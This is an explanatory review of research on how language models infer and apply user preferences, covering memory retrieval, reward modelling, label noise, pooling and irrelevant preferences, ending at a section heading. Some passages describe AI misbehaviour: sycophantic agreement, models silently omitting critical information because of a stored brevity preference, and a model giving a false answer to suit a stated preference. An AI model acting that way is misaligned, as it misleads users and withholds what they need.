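# How language models handle noisy, incomplete, changing and conflicting user preferences

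## What preference signals are and how they can mislead

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude run on these models, and their makers increasingly have them tailor answers to the person asking, which is called personalisation. Personalisation relies on preference signals, which are any evidence of what a user wants, whether a statement, a rating, a choice, a correction or a stored memory. An assistant can only infer a user's preferences from these signals, which can be wrong, partial, out of date, true only in some situations, or in conflict with one another.

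An explicit signal is a direct statement of a preference ("I don't like jazz"). An implicit signal is a remark or behaviour from which a preference can only be inferred. Feng, Ma and Chersoni (2026), in *Know It, Act on It*, give the example of a user who asks a chatbot to polish an email that happens to mention a peanut allergy. They planted 1,000 preferences in simulated chat histories and later asked about each one directly. Gemini 3.1 Flash recalled 99.5% of the preferences that users had stated outright, but only 56.1% of those mentioned in passing during another task. This gap matters because people mostly use chatbots for tasks such as emails, translations and code, and seldom state their preferences.

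### From a history to an answer

*Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) lists several ways to give a model preference signals: placing them directly in its input, fetching them from an external memory, and fine-tuning the model, which means training it further.

The memory route requires a memory system, which is software that extracts facts about a user from conversations, stores them and retrieves some of them later. Designs vary widely. Mem0, for instance, breaks conversations into short separate facts, while Zep links facts in a graph that keeps track of time. Extraction can drop qualifications that no later step can recover. For example, "I'm vegetarian, at least when I cook at home" may be stored as "user is vegetarian".

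The next step is retrieval, which selects the stored memories to show the model for the current request. The usual method converts the request and every memory into lists of numbers and picks the memories whose numbers are closest to the request's. An example prompt in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) gives the model the 20 most similar memories, with instructions to use the relevant ones and not to force in the rest. Similarity reflects subject matter, not whether a memory is accurate or current, so a request for dinner ideas will retrieve a three-year-old remark about food as readily as one from last week. Other systems skip the selection and insert a summary. In *Tailored to you* (2026), the prompt for the memory condition contained a summary of past conversations and an instruction not to mention having it. This makes it hard for users to notice or correct a bad memory.

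Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *POPI*, divide the path from preference signals to answer into two steps. An inference step turns the user's signals $s$ into a description of the user's preferences, $z = f(s)$, and a generation step produces an answer from the request $x$ and that description, $y = g(x, z)$. The system works out $z$ once and reuses it for every later request. Chen and colleagues openly state the assumption behind this design, which is that preferences stay fairly stable and do not depend on the request. They acknowledge that preferences evolve but think they are steady enough over the period that matters in many applications. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, reject the assumption, arguing that what people want shifts with context. How often the assumption holds is a central question in much of the research on unreliable preferences.

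### Turning comparisons into scores

Signals can also shape the model through training. Developers show people two answers to the same request, record which one they pick, and use the results to train a reward model: a model that learns from human comparisons to score how good an answer is. The assistant then undergoes training that favours high-scoring answers. The most common kind of reward model rests on a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

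$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

The left side of the equation is the probability that a judge prefers answer A to answer B. The answers' scores, $r_A$ and $r_B$, are unobserved, so training estimates them from the recorded choices. The logistic function, $\sigma$, maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half. If A scores 1 point higher than B, the probability is about 73%, and if it scores 3 points higher, about 95%. Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that only the difference between scores matters, so adding ten to every score changes no prediction. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible by minimising $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$. This penalty is about 0.05 when the chosen answer scores 3 points higher than the rejected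 one, and about 3 when it scores 3 points lower.

The formula allows for error, since a judge will sometimes pick the lower-scoring answer, but it has no separate term for the situation in which the judge chooses. Suppose a user always picks the short answer in the office and the long one at home, equally often. Unless the request itself reveals where the user is, the best fit gives both answers the same score, as it would for a user who chose by tossing a coin. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* questions whether a single score can represent preferences at all. The justification for using one comes from a theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern (1947): if a person's preferences obey a few axioms, including that the person can rank any two options and that the rankings never run in a circle, then a single utility function represents them. In the lecture's view, essentially none of these conditions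 holds for preference data. Preferences drift during labelling, depend on framing, can run in circles when the choice is complex, and have several dimensions that the score reduces to one.

### What lies behind a signal

A slightly richer model makes the possible faults easier to tell apart:

$$s_t = h(p_t, c_t, \varepsilon_t)$$

The signal at time $t$ ($s_t$) depends on the user's preference at that time ($p_t$), the situation ($c_t$) and random error ($\varepsilon_t$), such as a slipped finger or a misread question. The function $h$ turns these into a click or a sentence. The assistant receives only $s_t$, so a surprising signal always has more than one possible explanation.

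Noise is the error term, which makes the same user with the same preference give different evidence on different occasions. Researchers gauge it by test–retest agreement, which is how often a person gives the same judgement when asked the same question again later. A context-dependent preference holds in some situations and not in others, so the evidence varies with $c_t$. When a preference changes, $p_t$ itself changes, and evidence that was accurate earlier becomes out of date.

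Preferences are incomplete when the available signals do not cover the current question. (Decision theorists use "incomplete" for a person who has no ranking of two options. Here the person may well have a ranking, but the evidence for it is missing.) Preferences conflict when two or more signals support incompatible answers to the same request. Any of the other faults can cause a conflict, but some conflicts remain even when every signal is accurate and current, because the person wants incompatible things.

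No single remedy works for all of these problems. Averaging over many signals works well against noise because random errors tend to cancel, but it does harm when preferences change, because three years of old orders outweigh last month's. Relying on the latest signal fixes that problem, but then one accidental click can override a year of consistent evidence.

### One history, five explanations

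In January, a user tells an assistant "I am vegetarian". In March, the same account is used to book a table at a steakhouse, and in April to give a fish recipe a high rating. The assistant then receives a request to suggest a dinner.

| Explanation | What happened | A good reply |
|---|---|---|
| A mistaken click (noise) | The user tapped the wrong restaurant in March and the wrong recipe in April | A vegetarian dish, say mushroom risotto |
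| A preference never fully stated (incomplete) | The user avoids meat but eats fish, and had the salmon at the steakhouse | Fish or vegetables, no meat |
| A special occasion (context-dependent) | The user booked for a father's birthday, and later cooked fish for him | Risotto on an ordinary evening; something the father likes if he is coming |
| A real change (preference change) | The user gave up vegetarianism in February | Anything, steak included |
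| Another person on the account | A partner made the booking and rated the recipe | Risotto for the user, fish or steak for the partner, so it matters who is eating |

The equation assumes one person throughout, so it does not apply to the last row. Changing the weights of the three signals cannot fix this, because they describe two people, whose preferences should be recorded separately.

These explanations are not equally likely. A mistaken click is a good explanation for one odd signal but a poor one for two. If one action in fifty is a slip, the chance of two independent slips is one in 2,500. The two signals may also have different explanations. The booking might have been for a work dinner, while the fish rating might reflect a preference the user left out in January. The signals also differ in what they are evidence of. A high rating for a fish recipe suggests that somebody wanted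 to eat fish, but a booking at a steakhouse shows only that somebody meant to go there, and they may have planned to order a salad.

Risotto is tolerable under all five explanations, so it is probably the safe answer for one evening. Serving steak to a practising vegetarian is a worse mistake than serving risotto to a lapsed one. But an assistant that always makes the safe choice never offers the lapsed vegetarian a steak, and each risotto the user accepts becomes new evidence for the January preference. The right kind of further evidence would help. Several more fish recipes in May and June would make a slip less likely, and the absence of meat over the same months would make a complete change of diet less likely. Asking "do you eat fish?" would settle the second row but not whether the account is shared.

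Three signals are weak evidence, but personality might provide something more stable. The standard description of personality is the Big Five: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Each is a trait, meaning a person's stable tendency, whereas a state is how the person feels or acts in one situation. If traits predicted how readily someone abandons a diet, they could help distinguish a lapse from a lasting change. A state, such as a festive mood on one night in March, could explain the booking but would be little help in predicting what the person wants tonight.

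### Whether the signal reaches the answer at all

Choosing among the five explanations assumes that the January sentence still influences the April reply, but in 2024 models it often didn't. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2025) showed this with PrefEval, a test built from 1,000 pairs of a preference and a later question. The researchers designed each question so that a generic answer would probably violate the preference, as when someone who dislikes jazz asks what to do in New Orleans. Each preference comes in three forms: one plain sentence, a short exchange in which the user accepts or rejects options, and a longer conversation about something else in which a single sentence reveals the preference. The researchers inserted up to about 100,000 tokens (word fragments) of unrelated real conversations between the preference and the question.

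A second model, Claude 3 Sonnet, judged the free-form answers. An answer failed if it ignored the preference, acknowledged it but then contradicted it, invented a different one, or gave no useful help. The researchers checked 200 of these judgements by hand and found 5% of them wrong. In a multiple-choice version of the test, the model being tested must pick the one option out of four that respects the preference.

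When the question came almost immediately after a plainly stated preference, six models followed the preference between 62% and 80% of the time. With five exchanges in between, this fell to 18% to 32%, and with ten, to 10% to 17%. Adding a one-sentence reminder to consider what the user had said earlier raised five of the six models to between 85% and 99% at ten exchanges. This shows that the models could find the preference but mostly did not apply it without a reminder. Reminders became less effective as the distance grew, and at about 100,000 tokens Claude 3 Sonnet was down to 55%.

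Later models do better, but unevenly. On restaurant questions, Zhao and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3 followed 71% of preferences after ten exchanges with no reminder, and 5% after three hundred. *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* (2026) reports that Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, averaged 44.7% over the three forms, and 75.4% after training that used no human labels. These averages use a different split of the data, so they are not directly comparable with the 2025 figures.

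The evidence on larger recent models comes from successor tests. Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Towards Natural Personalization* that GPT-5's answers still got worse as the history grew longer and as users moved from stating preferences directly to hinting at them over several sessions. Feng and colleagues tested recall and use of the same preference separately. Even Claude 4.6 Sonnet, the best system in their comparison, acted on only about two-thirds of the preferences it could correctly report.

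PrefEval's main test treats each preference as accurate, permanent and applicable everywhere. In the equation, this means holding $p_t$ fixed and removing both the error and the situation. A model with a perfect score would therefore serve risotto under all five explanations. *HorizonBench* (2026) drops the assumption of permanence by having simulated users' preferences change after life events. The best of the 25 frontier models tested chose correctly 52.8% of the time, and all 25 leaned towards the outdated preference.

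Stronger use of memory also brings the opposite fault, over-personalisation, which means using information about a user where it does not help or makes the answer worse. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) gave eight models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, a still-valid preference and the same request in two situations, only one of which called for applying the preference. In one example, a user who drinks only hand-poured single-origin coffee is at a market counter with just enough credit for the self-serve urn. Claude Opus 5 picked the ordinary coffee when given four replies to choose from, but when writing its own answer, it advised skipping the urn and visiting another shop later. Depending on the model, both written answers suited their situations in only 3.6% to 18.3% of pairs, and the model applied the preference both times in 71% to 92% of pairs. These figures exclude answers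 that offered one option for each case, which some users would welcome. The test also lists the preference among 16 memories in the input, which is much closer to PrefEval's reminder than to a sentence buried in an old conversation.

A stored preference about style can harm the user. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) gave models a memory that the user likes short, simple answers, then tested them on 100 scenarios in which the question itself didn't ask for brevity. The memory caused every model to omit critical information in some scenarios, mostly without telling the user that anything was missing.

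## Noise: when the same user judges the same answer differently

A user who compares the same two answers twice may choose a different one the second time. This is noise if random error caused the switch and the user's preference and the situation stayed the same. Most methods for handling noise assume that errors are independent, so that one error does not make another more likely, and that they favour neither answer. Under those assumptions, collecting more judgements makes the majority choice more likely to match the true preference, provided each judgement is right more than half the time.

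When a user's preference changes, for example from long answers to short ones, the recent choices agree with one another and disagree with the older ones. With noise, the inconsistent choices are scattered over the whole period. Two judgements are too few to show either pattern, so a single disagreement could be noise or change.

Bias is an error that leans one way. A user might pick the longer of two answers because it looks more thorough, even when the shorter one would have been more useful. That user could make the same choice on every retest, and ten thousand more such choices would only make the assistant surer of the wrong conclusion. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, separate the two kinds of error in a formula, here slightly simplified:

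$$Y_i = m + \delta + \varepsilon_i$$

The answer to a question on the $i$-th asking can be written as $Y_i = m + \delta + \varepsilon_i$, where $m$ is the answer that best fits a single consistent set of values, $\delta$ is a persistent discrepancy, and $\varepsilon_i$ is a random fluctuation that averages zero. Averaging $n$ answers divides the typical fluctuation by $\sqrt{n}$ but doesn't change $\delta$. In one study, six language models estimated what a user would pay for flights, apartments and hotel rooms, and the researchers found large persistent discrepancies. In *From Citations to Contributions* (2026), a language model reproduced its own ratings of research articles more closely than human annotators reproduced theirs, but the paper warns that such a model may repeat the same bias every time.

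### Users judging answers to their own questions

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* measured noise in people's judgments of answers to questions they had really asked. Each participant ran a prompt in their own ChatGPT account to produce a personal profile and a list of recent questions, then added events from the past month. For each question, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 5 wrote one answer with nine retrieved memories and one with none. For each person, a language model then picked the 15 pairs of answers in which memory made the largest well-founded difference.

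Participants saw the two answers side by side, with no label showing which used memory, and compared them on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better". After removing failed attention checks and other abnormal responses, the researchers had 821 judgements from 87 people, including 148 ties.

One participant asked when to work on a presentation due the next day. The answer with memory suggested a block at noon because the participant's profile listed noon as their most productive time, but the participant found the answer without memory much better. Another participant asked whether to watch "them" in one sitting. Only the model with memory could identify "them" as three Spider-Man films, and the participant slightly preferred its answer.

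The researchers varied how strongly the prompt encouraged the use of memory:

| Instruction to the model | Preferred the answer with memory | Preferred the answer without | About the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative: use a memory only if it would meaningfully improve the answer | 43.3% | 40.6% | 16.1% |
| Ordinary: use memories where relevant | 38.7% | 41.9% | 19.4% |
| Aggressive: look for ways to bring memories in | 34.6% | 49.3% | 16.2% |

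Pushing the model to personalise more made its answers less popular. The averages combine very different results for different models. Under the ordinary instruction, people preferred Claude's answers with memory by 48.1% to 36.5%, but preferred Gemini's without it by 59.5% to 30.7%. The screening selected questions on which memory changes the answer a lot, so these figures probably do not hold for everyday requests.

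Ten participants came back three days later and judged 75 of the pairs again, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 cases (68.0%). They were more consistent when they had first rated their preferred answer "much better" (34 of 46, or 73.9%) than when they had rated it "slightly better" (17 of 29, or 58.6%).

### What 68% agreement implies

Suppose each judgement is wrong with probability $e$, independently of the others. Two judgements agree if both are right or both are wrong, so the agreement rate is

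$$a = (1-e)^2 + e^2, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad e = \frac{1 - \sqrt{2a - 1}}{2}$$

With $a = 0.68$, the square root is 0.6 and $e$ is 0.2, so one judgement in five is wrong. The share of pairs that disagree is higher, nearly one in three, because either judgement in a pair can be wrong.

Asking the user several times and taking the majority answer reduces errors. If each judgement is independently right 80% of the time, the majority of three is right with probability $0.8^3 + 3 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2 = 0.896$, where the first term covers all three being right and the second covers exactly two. With five judgements, the probability rises to 0.942. The same error rate limits how well a program can predict users' choices. A program that always predicted the user's true preference would match only 80% of single judgements, because the other 20% are wrong.

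These numbers are very uncertain. For 51 matches out of 75, the 95% confidence interval is about 57% to 79%, which corresponds to error rates from 31% down to 12%. That range is too narrow because it treats the 75 judgements as independent, although they came from ten people. The gap between "much better" and "slightly better" could also be due to chance. Choosing one answer the first time and "about the same" the second counts as disagreement, although it is a milder inconsistency than a reversal. A participant's situation may also change within three days. For example, someone whose presentation is over may read advice about preparing for it differently. Participants may also remember their first choice, which would raise agreement without making either judgement more accurate.

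The most important assumption is that every comparison has the same error rate. Suppose instead that people have firm preferences on 36% of pairs, which they always report correctly, and choose at random on the other 64%. They would agree with themselves in 36% + 32% = 68% of cases, which matches the observed rate. Asking three or five times would not help in this case, because the answers on the firm pairs are already right and the majority answer on the others is still random. Agreement on a single retest cannot distinguish the two accounts. The truth probably lies between them, so the benefit of repeated questions is probably smaller than the 89.6% and 94.2% suggest.

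Some evidence suggests that people give judgements with no preference behind them. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined 44 cases in which the same person had scored an identical exchange with a chatbot at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They classed 25 of these as non-attitudes, a survey-research term for answers people give without holding an opinion. One annotator had scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100. In another 14 cases, the researchers thought that people had formed a preference on the spot and weighed different things each time. One annotator gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which a reader could find either balanced or evasive. The researchers picked these cases for their inconsistency, so they provide little evidence of how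 common it is.

In a second dataset, where people rated how harmful various requests were, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent half of the annotators gave ratings about 13 points lower on average than the more consistent half. Leaving out the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests. Some of this may come from the scale, since a person who rates nearly everything at 100 has little room to be inconsistent. But if careless raters really are more lenient, adding more of them will not cancel the error.

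How consistently people judge also depends on the question. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two answers were, and later rated the same pairs again in reverse order. They gave exactly the same score in 16 of 24 cases for overall similarity, 18 for form and 19 for meaning. Repeating an exact score on a graded scale is harder than repeating a choice between two options, so these judgements seem more consistent than the preferences in the memory study, although 24 cases is a very small sample.

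### Predicting choices that are themselves unreliable

Developers often use a language model in place of users to compare answers. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tested this on the 291 pairs in which users had judged one answer "much better". GPT-5.2, given the question, the memories and both answers, matched the user's choice 58.1% of the time. Adding explicit criteria, including a warning against forced use of memory, raised this to 59.6%. Always picking the answer without memory would have matched the user's choice 55.0% of the time.

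The judge's errors came largely from a bias toward answers with memory. GPT-5.2 chose the answer with memory in 67.2% of pairs, whereas users chose it in 45.0%. Showing each pair in both orders and combining the two verdicts left accuracy at about 58%. Skywork-Reward-V2, an off-the-shelf reward model, chose the answer with memory 81.1% of the time when its input included the memories and 19.6% when it did not. It was inaccurate in both cases.

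The researchers then trained a predictor on users' own choices. They used a language model to propose criteria, based on examples, that might explain the choices, such as whether an answer assumes too much about the user. They reduced these to 12 measurable features and used logistic regression to weight them. The predictor scored 72.8% on people whose choices were not used in training. More headings and greater length received the largest weights, followed by the relevance of the memories. The three memory features alone gave 62.5%, and the other nine alone gave 67.0%. A retest cannot show whether users want headings or merely pick answers that have them.

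The 55% baseline makes this result look stronger than it is. The published figures imply that users chose the answer with memory in 34 of 45 Claude pairs but only 40 of 136 Gemini pairs. Always guessing the more popular version for each model would have been right about 64% of the time. The learned predictor beats that by 9 points, compared with 18 points over the 55% baseline.

The predictor's 72.8% accuracy leaves more room for improvement than the paper implies when it describes the figure as approaching the 73.9% retest agreement on strong preferences. Retest agreement compares two noisy judgements, whereas a perfect predictor would add no noise of its own. An agreement of 73.9% implies that users err about 15% of the time, so a perfect predictor would match about 85% of recorded choices, some 12 points more than this one. If the predictor's errors are unrelated to the users' errors,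 it identifies the underlying preference about 83% of the time. On the quarter of pairs where it was most confident, it matched 88.8% of choices. That is slightly above 85%, possibly because users err less on clear-cut pairs, though the quarter contains only about 73 pairs.

### Training on labels that may be wrong

During training, each recorded choice, or label, pushes the model's scores up or down. With the Bradley–Terry penalty, the strength of the push is $1 - \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$. In a clear case, where the model already scores the chosen answer 3 points higher, the push is about 0.05. If a slip reverses that label, the push is about 0.95 in the wrong direction, which is about 20 times as strong as the push from the correct label.

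Much of the recent work on noise uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. DPO does not use a separate reward model. It scores an answer by how much more probable the assistant makes it now than before training, and the penalty is otherwise the same.

The simplest precaution is to train only on strong preferences. According to *Decoding Alignment* (2025), Anthropic did this in 2022 by dropping ties and comparisons in which the worker had chosen the weakest available preference, then giving all the others equal weight. The memory study's restriction to "much better" choices works the same way. This removes many random choices, but it also removes mild preferences that are real, and a user's taste may consist mostly of those.

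Developers can instead use the strength of a preference as information. According to Lambert, Meta required a larger gap in scores for stronger preferences when training Llama 2, but dropped this for Llama 3 because the gains had diminished. Agreement between people can also indicate strength. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) points out that ordinary training treats a 3–2 vote the same as a 5–0 vote. *ResponseRank* (2025) used agreement among four annotators to rank comparisons by strength, which improved accuracy on a standard test of reward models by 3 percentage points. Using response times did not help. For a personal assistant, the equivalent of four annotators would be the same user judging the same comparison four times.

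Label smoothing keeps every comparison but trusts none of them completely. Let $L(d) = -\log \sigma(d)$ be the ordinary penalty when the chosen answer leads by $d$ points. For an assumed error rate $\varepsilon$, the smoothed penalty is

$$L_{\text{smooth}} = (1-\varepsilon)\,L(d) + \varepsilon\,L(-d)$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, this penalty is lowest when the model gives the chosen answer an 80% chance of winning, so the model never becomes very sure of any one label. But smoothing does not undo errors already in the data. If 20% of the labels are wrong and training treats each one as 80% reliable, the weight on the right answer falls to $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$. This is the same as the retest formula because smoothing acts like a second round of noise.

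A noise-corrected penalty subtracts the expected effect of the errors. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, proposed

$$L_{\text{robust}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L(d) - \varepsilon\,L(-d)}{1 - 2\varepsilon}$$

Suppose the preferred answer leads by $d$. With probability $1-\varepsilon$, the label is correct and contributes this penalty. Otherwise the label is reversed and contributes the same expression with $d$ and $-d$ exchanged. When the two are averaged according to their probabilities, the terms in $L(-d)$ cancel, leaving $L(d)$, the penalty that clean labels would have given. The correction also increases variability. In Chowdhury and colleagues' analysis, the bound on the error grows by a factor of $1/(1-2\varepsilon)$ and shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons. At 20% noise the factor is 1.67, so the same guarantee needs about 2.8 times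 as much data as clean labels would. At 40% noise it needs 25 times as much.

The method requires a value for $\varepsilon$, but using the retest's 20% would count people's wavering between answers with similar scores twice, because the Bradley–Terry formula already accounts for it. A gap of 1.4 points, for example, produces an 80–20 split without any reversed labels. A single $\varepsilon$ for all comparisons is also unrealistic, and *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) estimates a separate chance of reversal for each one.

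Two methods go further and use the model being trained to identify labels that may be wrong. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) starts with ordinary DPO, then estimates how likely each label is to be correct, reversed or a tie, and reinforces, reverses or neutralises the label in those proportions. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (RW-DPO; Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) gives each label a weight between 1 (trust it) and 0 (reverse it), where one half means ignore it. Labels consistent with the model's ranking of the answers keep a weight of 1, and labels that strongly conflict with it get a lower weight.

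Luo and colleagues compared the approaches by reversing some of 19,852 labels and using each approach to train a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on the result. A reward model then compared each trained model's answers with those of a model trained with ordinary DPO on the original labels. A score of 50% means the reward model rated the two models' answers equally good.

| Method | 10% reversed | 20% reversed | 30% reversed |
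|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| Label smoothing | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
| Robust DPO | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| RW-DPO | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

Smoothing did worse than no precaution, and robust DPO recovered only part of the loss, although both were given the true error rate. The two newer methods, RW-DPO and PLC-DPO, did not get worse as the noise increased, but why they work is less clear. Only 26% to 51% of RW-DPO's corrections fell on labels that the researchers had reversed, and PLC-DPO's fell on them no more often than chance. Both methods also beat ordinary DPO when no labels had been reversed, so some of their advantage may come from gentler training in general or from correcting mistakes in the original data. Cho and colleagues report better detection in their own tests, where a reversed label received a higher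 reversal score than an unaltered one about 73% of the time at 20% noise.

No method can reliably detect a wrong label when the two answers are close in quality. Luo and colleagues prove that, when a label has a 50% chance of being reversed, even a detector that knows the true gap $d$ between the answers errs with probability $1/(1+e^{|d|})$. This error rate is about 5% for a gap of 3 points and 27% for a gap of 1. Only collecting more judgements of the same pair can reduce it.

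These experiments also reverse labels at random, which is the kind of error the methods assume. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) instead reversed labels according to answer length, so that the errors favoured short answers. When 20% or more of the labels were wrong, Dr. DPO, a method designed to withstand noise, did worse than ordinary DPO. Correcting for random errors does not protect against bias and can make it worse.

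### What pooling costs a user with unusual tastes

A single user rarely judges the same pair five times, so developers get most of their repetition by pooling judgements from many people. This works very well against noise, because the overall preference can be almost perfectly stable even when each person's judgements are erratic. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a test of advertising in chatbot answers, repeatedly split people's judgements into random halves and estimated the overall preferences from each half. The reliability was 0.975 when the adverts were labelled and 0.966 when they were not, where 1 is perfect.

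Pooling users' judgments treats a minority preference as if it were a mistake. Suppose 90% of people prefer answers with headings, 10% prefer them without, and everyone chooses the answer they like less 20% of the time. In the pooled data, headings will win $0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 74\%$ of comparisons, which is close to the majority's rate of 80% but far from the minority's 20%. More data would make the 74% estimate more precise but wouldn't move it closer to either group's rate. If the majority were only 70%, the pooled figure would be 62%, which is somewhat closer to the minority's rate. *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (2024) proves that, in general, the pooled estimate misrepresents the minority more than the majority, and increasingly so as the majority grows.

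In this example, pooling users' answers and always following the majority is right for 90% of users, slightly more than the 89.6% from asking each user three times. But pooling is wrong for the same 10% of people every time, while asking three times gives everyone the same small risk of error. Those 10% may also be unusual in other ways. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) describes a user in the minority on formality, level of detail and style, for whom a pooled model is wrong on all three.

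Methods that let the model override labels could make this worse. A label against headings will conflict with the predictions of a model trained mostly on people who like headings, and PLC-DPO and RW-DPO use such conflicts to detect errors. Neither paper tested whether its method preserves real minority tastes. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) checked its corrections against people, who agreed with 92% of the labels its filter had reversed and 86% of those it had kept. But agreement from other people does not show that the original user made a mistake.

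A better approach starts from the majority's preference and lets a user's own choices override it. If 90% of people like headings, the odds that a new user likes them are 9 to 1. If a fifth of choices are slips, each choice against headings is four times as likely to come from someone who dislikes them. After one such choice, the odds are still 9 to 4 that the user likes headings, so the assistant should keep them and assume the choice was probably a slip. After two, the odds are 9 to 16, and the assistant should drop the headings.

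Developers can also pool data within groups of similar users. *PAFO* (2026) trains a reward model on everyone's data, then trains a copy further on a minority group's data, which requires knowing who belongs to the group. *P-GenRM* (2026) sorts users into typical profiles, some with many more users than others. Its accuracy was 65.32% when every judgement counted equally and 65.21% when every profile counted equally, so it was about as accurate for people with rare profiles as for the rest.

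*When Personalization Meets Reality* (2025) argues that personalisation can improve on the accuracy of a pooled model only up to the limit set by how consistent each user's own choices are. The pooled model is already good enough when everyone agrees. If people contradict themselves as often as they contradict one another, an assistant that closely fits each person's record will mostly learn their mistakes.

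## Irrelevant preferences and the accuracy of answers

An assistant with an accurate, up-to-date record of a user's preferences can still give a worse answer because of it when a preference is irrelevant to the question. Collecting more evidence about the user doesn't help, because the record is already correct.

Irrelevant preferences can harm an answer in three ways. Suppose a vegetarian asks which foods contain the iron that the body absorbs most easily. The correct answer is meat, so an assistant that names lentils is wrong. If the same user asks how to sleep better and gets only dietary advice, the answer is needlessly narrow, even if it is all true. And if the user asks whether a vegetarian diet is healthier than one with some fish, saying yes just to please them is what researchers call sycophancy.

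### Correct answers that turn wrong

In *Benchmarking and Improving LLM Robustness for Personalized Generation*, Okite, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured how often a preference leads a model to get a fact wrong. Their test, PERG, counts an answer as robust if it is correct and follows any preference relevant to the question. If no preference is relevant, the answer only has to be correct.

The test consists of about 7,200 multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, common sense and popular misconceptions. The relevant preferences are about presentation, such as a preference for concise answers, so they should affect how a model explains its answer but not which option it picks. In the relevant condition, the model receives one such preference. In the irrelevant condition, it receives five preferences about other matters, such as vegan skincare. The mixed condition places a relevant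 preference third in the irrelevant list.

The main measures use only the questions that a model answers correctly when it sees no preference. The breakage rate is the share of these that it gets wrong once preferences are added. Alignment failure is the share in which the answer doesn't follow the relevant preference. Robustness error is the share with at least one of these faults. For example, if 10 of 100 answers are wrong and 8 ignore the relevant preference, including 3 that are also wrong, the robustness error is 15%.

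Okite and colleagues tested fourteen models, all from 2025 or earlier. These are some of the results for the relevant condition, including the best and worst:

| Model | Breakage rate | Alignment failure | Robustness error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 5.0% | 0.6% | 5.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5.6% | 4.4% | 9.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 11.5% | 7.4% | 17.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 26.3% | 12.4% | 33.8% |
| Janus 7B | 21.9% | 19.5% | 34.6% |

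Janus is a version of Mistral 7B that its developers trained further on a wide range of user preferences. It followed preferences less often than the original model, so this kind of training does not guarantee better personalisation.

The breakage rate overstates the loss of accuracy because it counts answers that go from right to wrong but not those that go from wrong to right. The paper also reports how much the sets of correct answers with and without a preference overlap, so we can calculate how many went from wrong to right. For every 100 questions that GPT-4.1 got right without a preference, adding one made about 4 other answers right and 5 wrong, a net loss of about 1. For Mistral 7B, 13 became right and about 26 became wrong, a net loss of about 13, so it became much less accurate.

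Irrelevant preferences made about as many of Llama 3.3 70B's answers wrong (5.5%) as relevant ones did (5.6%). Trying to follow a preference is therefore probably not the main cause of this model's errors, and any added text about the user might have a similar effect. Irrelevant preferences did more harm by making models less likely to follow a relevant one. When relevant and irrelevant preferences were mixed, alignment failure rose from 4.4% to 15.9% for Llama 3.3 70B and from 12.4% to 34.1% for Mistral 7B.

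In some cases, though, the preference clearly caused the model to answer incorrectly. For example, without a preference, the model correctly answered that evil spirits can't possess people. When the user preferred answers with context and background, it discussed the beliefs of various cultures and then chose "Yes, people can be possessed by evil spirits." On questions about misconceptions, preferences for context or practical examples generally turned more correct answers into wrong ones than preferences for clarity did.

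### Answering first and tailoring afterwards

Prompting the models to reason step by step or criticise their own answers brought no consistent improvement, so Okite and colleagues split the work into two stages. In their method, Pref-Aligner, a model first answers the question without access to the preferences. A second copy then receives the question, the answer and the preferences, with instructions to edit the answer if a preference is relevant, to return it unchanged otherwise, and never to answer the question afresh.

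With this method, Llama 3.3 70B's breakage rate fell from 5.6% to 1.1% in the relevant condition. The gain was larger in the mixed condition, where its robustness error fell from 20.9% to 6.8%. Robustness error fell by 13% to 46% in each of the four models in the paper's main comparison.

Some models in the full results got worse. Qwen3-8B's breakage rate fell from 16.4% to 2.4%, but its alignment failure rose from 7.2% to 26.1%, so its robustness error rose from 20.5% to 27.4%. Janus's robustness error rose from 34.6% to 88.9% because its edited answers hardly ever followed the preference. The method protects facts by keeping preferences out of the first stage, but it depends on the second stage editing well.

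The method also relies on questions having the same correct answer for everyone. If a vegetarian asks for a dinner idea, the first stage may produce a steak recipe, which a light edit can't fix.

### Factual questions that resemble the user's history

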